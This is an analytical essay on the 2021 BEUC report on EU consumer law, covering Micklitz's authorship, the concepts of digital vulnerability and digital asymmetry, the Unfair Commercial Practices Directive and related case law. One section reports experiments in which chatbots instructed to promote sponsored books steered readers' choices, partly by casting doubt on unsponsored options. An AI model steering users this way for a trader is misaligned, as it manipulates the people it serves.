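# Hans-W. Micklitz on digital vulnerability and digital asymmetry: the 2021 BEUC report

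## The report, its authors and the consumer law it criticises

In March 2021 BEUC, the European consumer organisation, published *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, a report of about two hundred pages on how EU law protects consumers online. Helberger, Lynskey and four colleagues (2021) argue that shops, apps and platforms that study their users and adapt to them can make almost anybody open to exploitation, a condition they call digital vulnerability. EU law still treats vulnerability as an exception that applies to people who are infirm, credulous or of certain ages. The authors want it to address instead the imbalance that technology creates between trader and consumer, which they call digital asymmetry, and to require traders to prove that their data practices are fair.

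### Origin and authorship

BEUC is an umbrella body in Brussels whose members include Which? in Britain and Forbrukerrådet, the Norwegian Consumer Council. It is on the EU's register of interest representatives, and it intended the report to support its lobbying. The project behind the report began in late 2019 with support from the Adessium Foundation, a Dutch charity. *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2022), a BEUC position paper that shares the project's name, describes the project as "a research and advocacy effort". BEUC was worried about behavioural manipulation, the exploitation of people's weaknesses and personalisation that consumers cannot escape. It also thought that the largest platforms had become essential to modern life without taking on responsibilities to match. It grouped these problems into three research areas, each of which became one part of the report. A second study from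 the project, *The Regulatory Gap*, came out later in 2021.

BEUC, the consumer lobby that commissioned the report, had more or less decided before the research began that consumer law needed changing. The project description at the front of the report gives the primary aim as advocating changes to EU consumer law. The authors are academics who sign for their personal opinions only, and readers can check most of their arguments about statutes and judgments against the texts. Still, BEUC asked them to look for gaps, and it would be a mistake to read their case for reform as a neutral audit.

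Hans-W. Micklitz came to the project after a long career in European economic and consumer law. He studied law and sociology in Germany and Switzerland, became a professor at Bamberg in 1994, and held a chair of economic law at the European University Institute in Florence from 2007. The institute's notice of his departure, *Hans W. Micklitz Retires* (2019), lists *European Economic Law*, with Stephen Weatherill, and *The Politics of Justice in EU Private Law* among his books. When the BEUC report appeared, he had posts at the institute's Robert Schuman Centre and at the University of Helsinki.

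The Academia Europaea's biography, *Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz*, lists the control of commercial practices and of standard contract terms among his main contributions. He co-wrote a 2006 book about the commercial practices directive that the BEUC report sets out to rethink, and in 2014 he and Norbert Reich published a long study of how the EU's Court of Justice revived the law against unfair contract terms. The report's legal chapter relies heavily on a comparison between the two fields. It argues that a trader's data practices resemble the standard terms that a business drafts in advance and presents to every customer.

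Micklitz co-wrote two of the report's three parts. Part I, the longest, is by Natali Helberger, Micklitz, Marijn Sax and Joanna Strycharz. Helberger is a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, where Sax worked on ethics and Strycharz on persuasive communication, and the three chapters of Part I reflect this mix of fields. The first sets out digital vulnerability, drawing on philosophy and behavioural research. The second examines whether consumers can meaningfully consent to the use of their data, and what help they need once they have consented. The third turns to the law and presents digital asymmetry and the reversed burden of proof. *New study on consumer protection in the digital age* (2021), a post on a consumer-law blog, describes this legal analysis as the most ground-breaking.

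In Part II, Orla Lynskey, Micklitz and Peter Rott apply the same ideas to personalised prices and marketing, treating personalisation as a variation on the vulnerability that Part I describes. The three lawyers recommend, among other things, that traders should have to tell consumers, on request, which presumed preferences were used to set the price they see.

Lynskey and Rott wrote Part III without Micklitz. EU law already lets member states require suppliers of services such as electricity to serve everyone, and Lynskey and Rott propose similar duties for platforms that people need to take part in daily life. Such a platform would have to admit every interested consumer and offer access without processing personal data, and could suspend or exclude users only within limits. The European Commission could designate platforms that operate across borders, and a network of national regulators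 would supervise them.

The authors do not say who drafted which chapter of Part I. In Chapter III they quote a 1993 ruling of the German Constitutional Court on family members who had guaranteed loans, and a note credits the added emphasis to "H.-W. M." That fits Micklitz's expertise and suggests that he worked on the chapter, but it does not show that he wrote it or invented its central concept. BEUC may have encouraged the association with his name, since its position paper cites the report as "Micklitz, Helberger et al." although the title page lists the names alphabetically. One can safely say that he supports the idea of digital vulnerability, because he presented it under his own name in May 2023, in his slides *Digital and Financial Vulnerability in Payment Services* (2023).

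Part I's four authors also turned their first chapter into a journal article, Helberger, Sax and colleagues' *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022). The *Journal of Consumer Policy* received it in July 2021 and published it online on 22 December 2021 and in print in June 2022, so citations give either year. Its opening pages follow the report almost word for word. Among the changes is a concession that a trader can optimise its methods of selling without analysing personal data, a point for which the authors thank a colleague, Michael Veale. The article brought the argument to academic readers, and its acceptance by the journal is some evidence of the argument's quality. But because the report and the article make the same argument, they are not two independent sources for digital vulnerability.

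### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The report mainly criticises the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), which governs how businesses market and sell to consumers throughout the EU, before, during and after a sale. The directive remains in force, but on 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would repeal the UCPD and re-enact its substance as a regulation, which applies directly rather than through 27 national laws. Parliament and Council have yet to take positions.

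The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* prohibits unfair practices in Article 5. A practice is unfair if it is contrary to professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Professional diligence means the special skill and care that one may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. Because a practice must meet both conditions, careless conduct that changes nobody's decision is not unfair under this definition, nor is a sales method that changes many decisions but respects honest practice.

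The average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical average. In a 1998 case about egg labelling, the Court of Justice described this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The European Parliament and Council included the description in the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, and added that courts should take account of social, cultural and linguistic factors. The standard reflects a view of how markets ought to work. If consumers can look after themselves by reading and comparing, the law can leave traders considerable freedom and concentrate on the accuracy of what they say. Helberger and colleagues see here a tension found throughout consumer law between protecting the weaker party and treating consumers as autonomous players in the market.

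Article 5(3) makes an exception for vulnerable consumers. It covers practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product "because of their mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The trader must also have been able to foresee the effect. If these conditions are met, the court judges the practice from the standpoint of an average member of that group. Helberger and colleagues paraphrase the rule as also requiring that the trader targeted the group, but the article requires only foreseeability, so the exception is slightly wider than their paraphrase suggests.

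The exception can change the outcome of a case, as an offline example shows. A door-to-door salesman offers a burglar alarm at €9 a week. The second page of the contract gives the term as five years and the total as €2,340. On an ordinary street, a court would ask how a reasonably observant buyer responds. That buyer turns the page and decides with the total in mind, so the court would probably rule for the salesman. Suppose he uses the same words and the same contract in a residence for people with dementia. The residents form an identifiable group, their infirmity is of a kind that the article lists, and he can foresee that many will sign without turning the page. The court would then ask how the average resident responds, and it would rule against the salesman if he also fell short of professional diligence.

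Vulnerable status under the UCPD gives consumers little additional protection. Helberger and colleagues point out that in human rights law, the status can create special duties for the state. Under the UCPD, it gives traders no additional duty to inform or protect, and aiming a sales message at vulnerable people is not in itself unfair. They mention one exception, a rule about practices directed at children. Otherwise, the status only determines the perspective from which a judge assesses a practice. In their 2022 article, Helberger and colleagues went further and called the role of this standard in practice "extremely limited".

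Their deeper objection is that the traits that count, infirmity, age and credulity, all lie within the person. The definition leaves out how often a trader approaches someone, in what setting, and how badly a poor decision would hurt that person. Lawyers disagree about whether the list of traits is exhaustive, but a longer list of the same kind would not answer this objection. The dementia residence is an easy case because the group is visible from the street. A trader whose software detects that one customer stops reading contracts late at night has found an equally profitable weakness, and that customer may be young, healthy and sceptical.

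The directive also has a third standard, which the report's foreword omits when it describes the law as dividing consumers into the vulnerable and the rest. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, Article 5(2) requires the court to consider the average member of that group, even if nobody in it is infirm or credulous. One could try to extend this rule to people an algorithm has targeted for the same weakness, but it becomes awkward to apply as targeting gets finer, because there is no average member to consider when the group is a single person.

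### The order of the tests, and the neighbouring laws

A court considers the directive's most specific prohibitions first and the general definition in Article 5 last. Helberger and colleagues compare this structure to an upside-down pyramid.

Annex I of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Courts may condemn only these practices without a case-by-case assessment, and they do not apply the average consumer test to them. National parliaments cannot add to the list, because the directive fully harmonises this area of law and only the EU legislature can make additions.

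If nothing on the list fits, the court turns to two more specific prohibitions. Articles 6 and 7 cover misleading practices, which include false or deceptive statements and the omission of important information. Articles 8 and 9 cover aggressive practices, in which harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. The standard here is again the average consumer, since Article 8 refers to that consumer's freedom and decision. Helberger and colleagues accept that a judge may adopt a vulnerable group's standpoint at this stage too, but in a footnote citing the consumer lawyer Geraint Howells, they note doubt about whether the exception extends to aggressive practices.

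Professional diligence comes last and covers conduct that the earlier rules miss. This order matters for a new kind of practice because a claimant needs little argument against a blacklisted practice, but under the later rules must show how the trader's conduct affected, or was likely to affect, the decisions of a hypothetical, fairly capable consumer.

The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 (UCTD) lets courts strike out unfair standard terms, and is relevant when a trader writes its data practices into its terms and conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the conditions for processing personal data and for valid consent, and gives individuals rights over data about them.

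These laws also differ in who can go to court. The UCPD and the UCTD require every member state to let consumer authorities, consumer organisations or both seek an injunction, an order that stops the practice for everyone. The UCPD has offered individuals fewer options, although a 2019 directive added Article 11a, which covers their remedies in the civil courts. The GDPR relies mainly on data protection authorities and the people whose data are involved, and it left member states to decide whether consumer organisations could sue. A 2020 directive on representative actions closed much of that gap by adding the GDPR to the laws that approved organisations can enforce. Even so, Helberger and colleagues regard the two consumer directives as the most important tools for consumer organisations, which helps to explain why a report about data focuses on the UCPD, a law on selling.

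## Digital vulnerability: why any consumer can be exploited online

Helberger and colleagues locate vulnerability in the relation between a consumer and whoever has power over her, whereas the UCPD ties it to the consumer's own traits. They start from the philosopher Joel Anderson's minimal definition, by which a person is vulnerable to the extent that she cannot prevent events that would undermine what is important to her. In a market, the question becomes how far traders can affect what a consumer decides, wants and does in ways that she would not endorse on reflection and cannot prevent.

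Under this definition, vulnerability comes in degrees. A consumer can become more vulnerable without changing, for example when a trader finds out how to influence them.

### Sources and states of vulnerability

The authors take the idea that vulnerability is universal from Martha Albertson Fineman, an American legal theorist. Fineman holds that vulnerability follows from having a body. Anyone can fall ill or get hurt, so "no individual can avoid vulnerability". On this view, vulnerability is the rule, whereas the directive treats it as an exception. But physical vulnerability does not show that everyone can be manipulated by a countdown timer on a shopping site, so the authors need further premises about how digital markets work.

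Helberger and colleagues take their vocabulary from the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds, who separate the sources of vulnerability from its states. Inherent sources are part of being human, such as the need for health and for other people. Situational sources arise from circumstances and may last for days or years. A humiliating incident at work can leave someone open to bad influences for a few days, and a long illness can do so for months. Helberger and colleagues also count data collection as a situational source, because a trader with enough data about a person can work out how to influence them.

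The state of a vulnerability is dispositional while it is only potential, and occurrent once something has triggered it. The philosophers give the example of childbirth, which can kill. Any woman who could become pregnant has a dispositional vulnerability to its dangers. Once she is pregnant, things like her medical history, her income and how far she lives from a hospital determine whether that vulnerability is occurrent.

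The commercial counterpart is the persuasion profile, a set of estimates of which influence techniques work best on a particular person. Suppose a shop infers from its records that one customer tends to buy when he reads that stock is low, but ignores claims that a product is popular. While the shop leaves this estimate unused, he is dispositionally vulnerable. If it then uses a low-stock message to sell him a suitcase he would not otherwise have bought, his vulnerability becomes occurrent. The authors think we should ask whether traders ought to collect such profiles at all, even before they use them.

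### How online environments find weaknesses

Every shop has a choice architecture, even if it is only the order of its shelves. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their book *Nudge*, where they mostly had in mind settings that are designed once and then left in place. Helberger and colleagues argue that an online trader can collect data on how people respond, change the setting at any moment and show different versions to different people. With these abilities combined, the trader can run a cycle of experiments.

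A clothing retailer with an app, for example, can record what visitors look at, when, and on what device. It can then run an A/B test, showing half of them a countdown timer at the checkout and the other half none. If the results suggest that the timer raises sales a little overall but a great deal among people who shop after midnight, the retailer can keep it for them and drop it for everyone else. The midnight shoppers' purchases then supply data for the next test, perhaps of a shorter timer. Small companies can do this too, because Google and others sell developers ready-made tools.

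The software could exploit tired people without anyone at the retailer deciding to do so, because it looked for whatever raised sales and exploiting tiredness raised them. The authors call digital vulnerability architectural because it comes from the design of the environment and the way the trader keeps adjusting it. They even say that vulnerabilities are the product of digital consumer markets, not an unfortunate by-product.

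That goes too far, because a sales figure cannot show whether a change served customers or wore them down. The same test would also have favored a clearer size chart, which raises sales by helping people. The authors are right that these systems can find weaknesses without anyone looking for them, but this does not show that finding them is the systems' purpose.

Digital vulnerability is also relational, since it grows with the relationship between consumer and trader. The longer someone uses a service, the more the trader knows about her and the more precisely it can adjust what she sees. A platform can use what it knows about users to redesign its privacy settings so that users share more, which adds to its knowledge. Leaving also gets harder as the consumer forms habits. The authors compare this to a situational monopoly, in which competitors exist but a customer's circumstances keep her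 from turning to them.

Trust makes the relationship riskier. Trusting someone means accepting the possibility of betrayal, so a trusting customer is by definition dispositionally vulnerable. This is not a problem if the trader deserves the trust. But a trader can gain trust without being trustworthy, because trust is a state of mind and trustworthiness depends on the facts. The retailer that tested countdown timers can also test which colours, phrases and seals make people feel safe, and adopt the ones that work without becoming any safer to deal with.

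### The health app

Health apps illustrate all of these points. Helberger and colleagues name MyFitnessPal, Headspace and Strava, which offer a basic service free and charge for extras. A user who keeps coming back is worth money because she sees more advertising, may eventually pay for the premium version, and generates data that the provider can sell or use to improve its advertising and premium offers. The provider therefore wants to keep her for a long time, and it can make this attractive to her by pointing out that the better the app knows her, the better it can help her live healthily. In response, she gives the app her data and lets it influence her decisions about food, exercise or sleep.

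In the 2022 article, Helberger and colleagues add that this offer is unusually hard to refuse because everyone needs health and many people treat it as a sign of good character. They also cite Apple's advice to app developers, in which Apple quotes a developer who tries to build trust from the first session, expecting that many users will later want to pay.

Suppose a woman logs her meals and weight in an app for a year. The provider can see that she tends to open the app late in the evening after missing her targets, and that she responds strongly to messages about lost progress. It could use this to send her encouragement the next morning, or to offer her an annual subscription at eleven at night with a warning that her progress is at risk. Her need for health is an inherent source of vulnerability, while the year of records and the missed targets that evening are situational sources. She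 has been dispositionally vulnerable for months. If she buys a subscription that she would have turned down in the morning, the vulnerability has become occurrent.

The authors see only a thin line between using such data to support someone and using it against her. They do not document any of the apps they name crossing that line, so the example shows that providers can use data against consumers, but not how often they do.

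### What exactly the authors claim

The report claims that "most if not all consumers are potentially vulnerable" in digital marketplaces, but within a few lines it also calls digital vulnerability "a universal state of defencelessness". Its argument supports only the first, more cautious claim. It gives reasons to think that a trader could find some moment and some technique that would work on almost anyone, but it doesn't show that nobody can resist. Micklitz repeated the phrase about defencelessness in his 2023 slides, where he also wrote that every consumer is dispositionally vulnerable and has a persuasion profile. If he means that some trader holds such a profile of every consumer, neither the slides nor the report gives evidence for it.

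Universal exposure is not unfair in itself either. Helberger and colleagues say that the real unfairness begins only when a seller targets a dispositional vulnerability to influence someone's behaviour adversely. By this test, the retailer does nothing unfair by merely knowing about its midnight shoppers, but it may act unfairly when it aims the timer at them.

"Adversely" is the important word here. The authors also describe traders using our vulnerabilities to make us take decisions we would not otherwise have taken, but most successful advertising changes decisions. An advertisement that tells a diabetic about a better glucose monitor targets his illness, and he may be grateful for it. The report needs an account of when influence becomes exploitation, and the concept of vulnerability does not provide one.

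The report's summary calls digital vulnerability relational and architectural, and treats lack of privacy separately as something that contributes to it. Among other changes, the 2022 article by Helberger and colleagues makes "data-driven" a third defining feature. This is slightly at odds with their concession that traders can optimise without analysing personal data. If a trader can learn what works from anonymous totals, a consumer who guards her privacy perfectly will still meet an environment tuned to people like her.

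The article also gives an example of each feature. The health app illustrates long relationships of trust. Pokémon Go, a free game in which players walk around the real world to collect virtual creatures, illustrates lack of privacy. Players can buy incubators to hatch eggs, but the company decides what is inside. Niantic, the developer at the time, could vary the contents, watch how incubator sales responded, and then offer the most popular creatures for a limited period alongside a discount. Facebook illustrates architecture, because it has brought messaging, news and shopping together so that users seldom need to leave. The authors suggest that these users may give up more data and money than they would if they felt free to go elsewhere.

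The article is firmer on the law than Part I's first chapter. It calls for a revision of the UCPD because courts would have to stretch Article 5(3) considerably to cover digital vulnerability. It also warns legislators against the word "manipulation", which implies intent, because the design matters rather than the designer's purpose. This is sensible, since the retailer's software could find tired shoppers without anyone intending it. Yet the article still locates unfairness at the point where a seller "decides to target" a vulnerability to influence behaviour, which sounds very much like intent.

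### Does knowing the person make persuasion work?

The report is conceptual and contains no experiments. It assumes that a trader who knows more about a person can persuade that person more effectively. Researchers have since tested this assumption with AI chatbots, and the results so far are less alarming than the persuasion profile suggests.

In the largest test, which concerned politics rather than purchases, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models received personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and the researchers also trained some on details such as age, gender and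 party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. By comparison, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 points to 10.60.

Another part of the experiment resembles the retailer's cycle of testing and adjusting. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and then had it choose among at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.32 points for two open-source models, but only about 0.6 on average for commercial ones. Learning what works on people in general seems to have been at least as useful as knowing about the individual. Persuasion profiles could still have strong effects, because the study's personal data came from a short questionnaire, while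 a trader may have years of records of what a customer actually did.

The best recent evidence on purchases is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, having secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. With a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, it was 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

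These participants were regular readers choosing a book, not a vulnerable group in the directive's sense, yet a chatbot with which they had never interacted before shifted a large share of their choices. This is good evidence for the architectural part of the argument, but weaker evidence for the part about personal profiles, because Salvi and colleagues did not randomise personalisation. The chatbots often personalised their pitch unprompted, and conversations in which they did so more for sponsored books were 11.8 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice. But people who were already interested may have told the chatbot more about themselves. A cruder technique, adding caveats and warnings to unsponsored books, had the strongest association with sponsored choices, at 20.9 percentage points.

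It is also unclear how much these readers lost. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After learning about the sponsorship, about five percentage points fewer kept it in the conditions with a persuasive chatbot. The researchers infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, but this inference is shaky because most people in every condition preferred the dollar. Still, if someone stands by a choice after hearing how a trader steered it, it is not obvious that she would reject that influence on reflection.

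A message based on a wrong profile can work less well than one based on no profile. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports experiments in which charity appeals tailored to the recipient's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both studies.

### If everyone is vulnerable, who needs help most?

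The best-known objection to universal vulnerability is that it hides the people who are worst placed. Helberger and colleagues report it fairly, quoting one critic of Fineman, Cole, who complains that the concept has become so broad "as to obscure the needs of specific groups and individuals". Another, Cooper, wants the theory to take account of identity and privilege. A universal label may also repeat the fault it was meant to cure, because it would replace the law's two categories, the vulnerable and the rest, with a single one. On a related point, the consumer lawyer Norbert Reich would keep vulnerability as a legal category separate from the ordinary weakness of any consumer facing a business.

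Helberger and colleagues reply more fully in their 2022 article. They explain that calling everyone dispositionally vulnerable does not mean that everyone is equally vulnerable or actually suffers. A naive user may run a much higher risk of being misled than someone who understands the technology. People also respond to different tactics, such as news of what friends have bought or a brightly coloured button.

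This answers the logical objection, but it is less help to a regulator with a limited budget, who must decide which practices to pursue first and on whose behalf. She needs to know who is harmed, and the evidence on that is poor. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, reviewed it in 2024 for the advice charity Citizens Advice. It found about 2,000 papers on online choice architecture and judged only 29 relevant and good enough to include. For eight of the practices it examined, it found no study of whether vulnerable groups suffer more.

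The findings suggest that disadvantage matters, though not uniformly. In a Citizens Advice survey, 26% of consumers said they had signed up for a subscription by accident. The figure was 46% both among people with mental health problems and among people receiving Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit for those on low incomes. These are self-reports, but the gap is large. Yet in an experiment with a simulated shop that ranked headphones in different ways, people in these two groups were less likely than others to overspend, while shoppers over 55 overspent more.

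These findings give some support to both sides. A quarter of all consumers is far too many for the law to treat as an exception, and a group that does badly with subscriptions may do well with rankings, as one would expect if vulnerability depends on the situation. But critics fear that a universal label will hide differences like the one between 26% and 46%. The sensible course is to protect everyone while giving priority to the practices that hit disadvantaged people hardest. The authors' account allows this, but they do not say how to do it.

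A more radical objection is that the concept leaves the economic system unchanged. If the aim is to restore consumers' ability to choose freely, success means a better-functioning market in which companies still make money by extracting data from people's lives. Fairer choices would not by themselves produce a fairer distribution of wealth or power. Helberger and colleagues partly answer this objection by calling for an end to data monopolies and writing that fairness requires changing markets as well as empowering consumers. But their test of unfairness is whether a trader has distorted a consumer's decision, so anyone mainly concerned with who owns the data and who profits from it will need a different concept.

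### A rival account: exploitation without vulnerability

The law may not need the concept of vulnerability. Brenncke (2023), in *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law*, starts from the act of exploitation. In this theory, a trader exploits a consumer when it gains by taking advantage of her characteristics or circumstances in a way that violates a standard the law protects and so harms her. Taking advantage of a bias is not enough, because everybody has biases and ordinary commerce would then be full of exploitation. Brenncke argues that exploitation is wrong because it violates the consumer's autonomy.

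He argues against adding vulnerability to this list because neither a narrow nor a broad definition would work. If vulnerability is defined narrowly, as a trait of certain groups, it conflicts with rules that already protect everyone, such as Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive. Under that article, any customer, however shrewd, is entitled to her money back if an airline sold her travel insurance through a pre-ticked box. If vulnerability is defined broadly, as everyone's constant susceptibility to harm, it adds nothing, because a claimant must show harm anyway, and anyone who has suffered harm was evidently susceptible to it.

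Brenncke seems to be right about how to judge a completed sale. Once a court has established that the retailer wrongfully took advantage of a midnight shopper, it gains nothing by adding that she was vulnerable. His account also addresses the question of what separates exploitation from ordinary selling, which the report leaves open. But the broad concept of vulnerability can still be useful before any sale. A trader that has spent years learning how to influence its customers, but has not yet used that knowledge against them, has exploited nobody. To regulate such a trader, the law needs a way to describe the power the trader already holds.

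## Digital asymmetry: from a description of consumers to a legal test

Helberger and colleagues use "digital asymmetry" instead of "vulnerability" when they turn to the law, because they fear that the word "vulnerability" would mislead lawyers.

### Choosing the word

Lawyers already use "vulnerable" in at least two senses. In the UCPD, it refers to consumers who are an exception to the average consumer. In the laws on energy, telecommunications and other regulated services, it distinguishes customers who need special help from normal ones. To accept that every consumer is vulnerable, a judge would have to set both meanings aside, and the authors doubt that judges would do so.

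Micklitz and his co-authors considered several other words. The Court of Justice often speaks of the "weak" consumer in cases on contract terms, but people tend to reject that label until something has gone wrong, and the co-authors expected businesses and politicians to resist it too. "Inferiority" has the same problem. "Imbalance" would require a definition of power, which lawyers have struggled to provide outside competition law, and it might fit only the largest platforms. They chose "asymmetry" because it can cover more than imbalances of power and emphasizes how traders use technology.

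The authors avoid the word "power" largely for tactical reasons, and they say openly that the choice of name is politically as well as legally crucial. But this only postpones the difficulty of explaining what power means, because the prohibition they later rely on most heavily concerns traders who exploit "a position of power".

Micklitz and his co-authors distinguish an external, structural side of digital vulnerability from an internal, dispositional side. The external side consists of the digital relationship with the trader, the choice architecture, the infrastructure behind it and the gap in knowledge. The internal side is how well a particular person copes. Suppose two brothers use the same shopping app, and one ignores its countdown timers while the other buys in a panic. Both face the same external structure and differ only in how well they cope with it. Micklitz and his co-authors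 want the law to start with the external structure, which in this example is the app.

They also warn against confusing digital asymmetry with information asymmetry, the idea that a seller knows more about a product than the buyer. In its 1993 ruling on family loan guarantees, the German Constitutional Court told civil judges to examine whether unusually harsh terms resulted from structurally unequal bargaining power. According to Helberger and colleagues, that idea never reached the everyday review of standard terms. Lawyers replaced it with information asymmetry, for which the obvious remedy is more information.

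### Can more information solve the problem?

The authors are sure that information "in whatever form" cannot remedy the asymmetry, because consumers are structurally unable to understand the digital architecture. If this premise were false, legislators could leave the technology alone and ask for clearer notices.

The evidence that Helberger and colleagues had in 2020 certainly counts against privacy notices. They cite a 2012 estimate by the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor that an average user would need 244 hours a year, about forty minutes a day, to read the privacy policies of every website she visits. They also cite a 2019 study by Christine Utz and colleagues as finding that 57% of the most popular websites in the EU used design to steer visitors towards consent. Typical methods were a brightly coloured accept button, settings hidden behind an obscure link, and pre-ticked boxes.

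Information and control can even make people less careful. In experiments by Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein, some participants were given more control over disclosing information, but no more control over who could then see and use it. They worried less and disclosed more, even when strangers were just as likely, or more likely, to see the information. The researchers called this the control paradox. Similarly, Strycharz, Helberger and two colleagues later reported that people who received the information the GDPR requires felt that consenting was less risky.

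None of this quite shows that information cannot work. Cranor's figure measures the burden on consumers of reading everything themselves, but a consumer organisation or a regulator could do it for them. The 57% figure shows that many traders do not want visitors to choose freely, but it is weak evidence of how visitors would respond to an honest notice. Utz and colleagues found that people engaged more with notices that gave them more options. The report's own second chapter suggests many ways to improve information, such as warnings about specific personal risks, training in how to refuse, and expiry dates for consent. These would be pointless if information were useless in every form.

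The report makes two better arguments, which don't depend on how well anyone reads. First, the relevant information may not exist when the consumer consents, because the trader doesn't yet know how it will combine and use the data. Second, consent affects other people. Once enough customers have shared their data, a trader can infer missing facts about similar people who never agreed to anything, and notices to the customers who did agree can't protect these other people.

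In the 2026 bookselling experiment, a label and a warning had no significant effect. This result also supports the authors, though the experiment tested only one kind of disclosure about one kind of persuasion. Still, it is hard to conclude from this evidence that disclosure should be the main defence. Helberger and colleagues discuss a more promising approach, in which the law would forbid some uses of data even with consent, permit others without it, and leave consumers to decide only about the rest.

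### Data exploitation strategies

Digital asymmetry is a condition consumers are in, but courts need a trader's conduct to judge, so the report introduces the "data exploitation strategy", a trader's commercial plan for collecting and using consumer data. The strategy has a ground level, the technology, and a surface level, the privacy policy or standard terms through which the trader presents the technology to consumers. For a health app, the ground level includes the software that learns when a user is likely to pay, and the surface level is the document she accepts when she installs it.

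They prefer "data exploitation strategy" to "data privacy policy" because it emphasizes the business plan. They observe that the GDPR uses the word "commercial" only four times in 88 pages. But "exploitation" also implies that the practice is wrong. Under their definition, a bookseller that emails customers about the next volume in a series has a data exploitation strategy, though few people would say that it exploits anyone.

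The legal step is easier to accept. Under the UCPD, a commercial practice includes any conduct by a trader directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and a plan to use data for selling seems to qualify. The report compares such plans to standard contract terms. In both cases, the trader designs the arrangement in advance and the customer can only accept or reject it. Offering privacy settings does not make this a negotiation, because the trader also decides which options to include.

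When research for the 2021 BEUC report finished in December 2020, it was still uncertain whether consumer organisations could go on challenging data practices in court. Facebook and others argued that the GDPR alone determined who could enforce data protection, and in May 2020 the German Federal Court of Justice had referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. The report assumes that consumer law will continue to apply alongside the GDPR.

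In April 2022, the Court held in *Meta Platforms Ireland* that national law may allow a consumer association to sue over data protection breaches without a mandate from anyone affected and without showing that the company infringed a particular person's rights. The processing need only be liable to affect the rights of identifiable people, and the association can rely on the rules against unfair commercial practices or invalid standard terms. The ruling helped the report's project, but it was about who may sue. A theory of structural unfairness requires that a data practice can be unfair under the UCPD even if it complies with the GDPR, and the ruling did not settle whether it can.

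### The alter ego

Personalisation seems to threaten this route to court. Consumer organisations can challenge standard terms because the same terms affect everyone. In Germany, they usually prove that terms are standard by showing that three customers received them. If every customer sees a different price, message and contract, there may not be three customers with the same terms, and an organisation would have no interest to defend beyond each individual's own.

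In Part II, Lynskey, Micklitz and Rott reply that personalised marketing addresses an "alter ego" rather than the actual individual. The alter ego has four components: objective facts such as age, sex and place of residence; preferences inferred from what someone does online; information about friends and colleagues; and proxies, which are standardised guesses that fill the gaps. Their example is a "person" called HM, for Hans Micklitz, who has Micklitz's preferences but is not Micklitz. The data predict how people of the HM type behave. Since the trader builds every alter ego with the same techniques, they regard personalisation as a form of standardisation and conclude that consumer organisations can challenge the techniques collectively.

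I̲n practice this is a strong argument.

The retailer in the earlier example may show its timer to one customer and not to another, but it applies a single rule to both, and a court can examine that rule. The Court of Justice had also accepted in 2015 that a practice aimed at a single consumer falls within the UCPD. The report goes further than it needs to when it claims that personalisation "puts an end to individualisation" and turns the person into a commodity, because a consumer organisation can challenge a common technique whether or not that claim is right.

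If the alter ego is largely guesswork about types of people, a persuasion profile is less intimate than it sounds, which is also in some tension with Part I's concern that traders know each of us too well. The two parts are compatible, because a crude guess can still raise sales across a million customers. But the harm then looks more like a statistical pattern than a precise attack on one person's weakness, which makes it well suited to collective action.

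### Undue influence

The authors find nothing on the UCPD's blacklist that resembles digital asymmetry. They also set aside the rules on misleading practices, which deal with defective information. That leaves aggressive practices, particularly undue influence, which the directive defines as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The practice must also be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

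Power is the easier element to establish. Helberger and colleagues argue that it can be intellectual or technological as well as economic, though some scholars would confine it to economic power. A trader that controls the software and has studied how customers respond to it plausibly has such power. Pressure is harder to establish, as two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) show.

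The CJEU's *Wind Tre* (2018) concerned SIM cards that Wind and Vodafone sold in Italy with internet and voicemail services already switched on. Customers paid for using these services unless they asked the company to deactivate them, and some phones went online without their owners' knowledge. The Italian competition authority fined Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000. The Court held that this was "inertia selling" if the national court confirmed that the companies had not told buyers enough about the services and their cost. Inertia selling is a blacklisted practice in which a trader demands payment for something the consumer did not request. The Court gave no weight to the fact that customers could have switched the services off, because the average buyer might not know about them or have the skill to do so.

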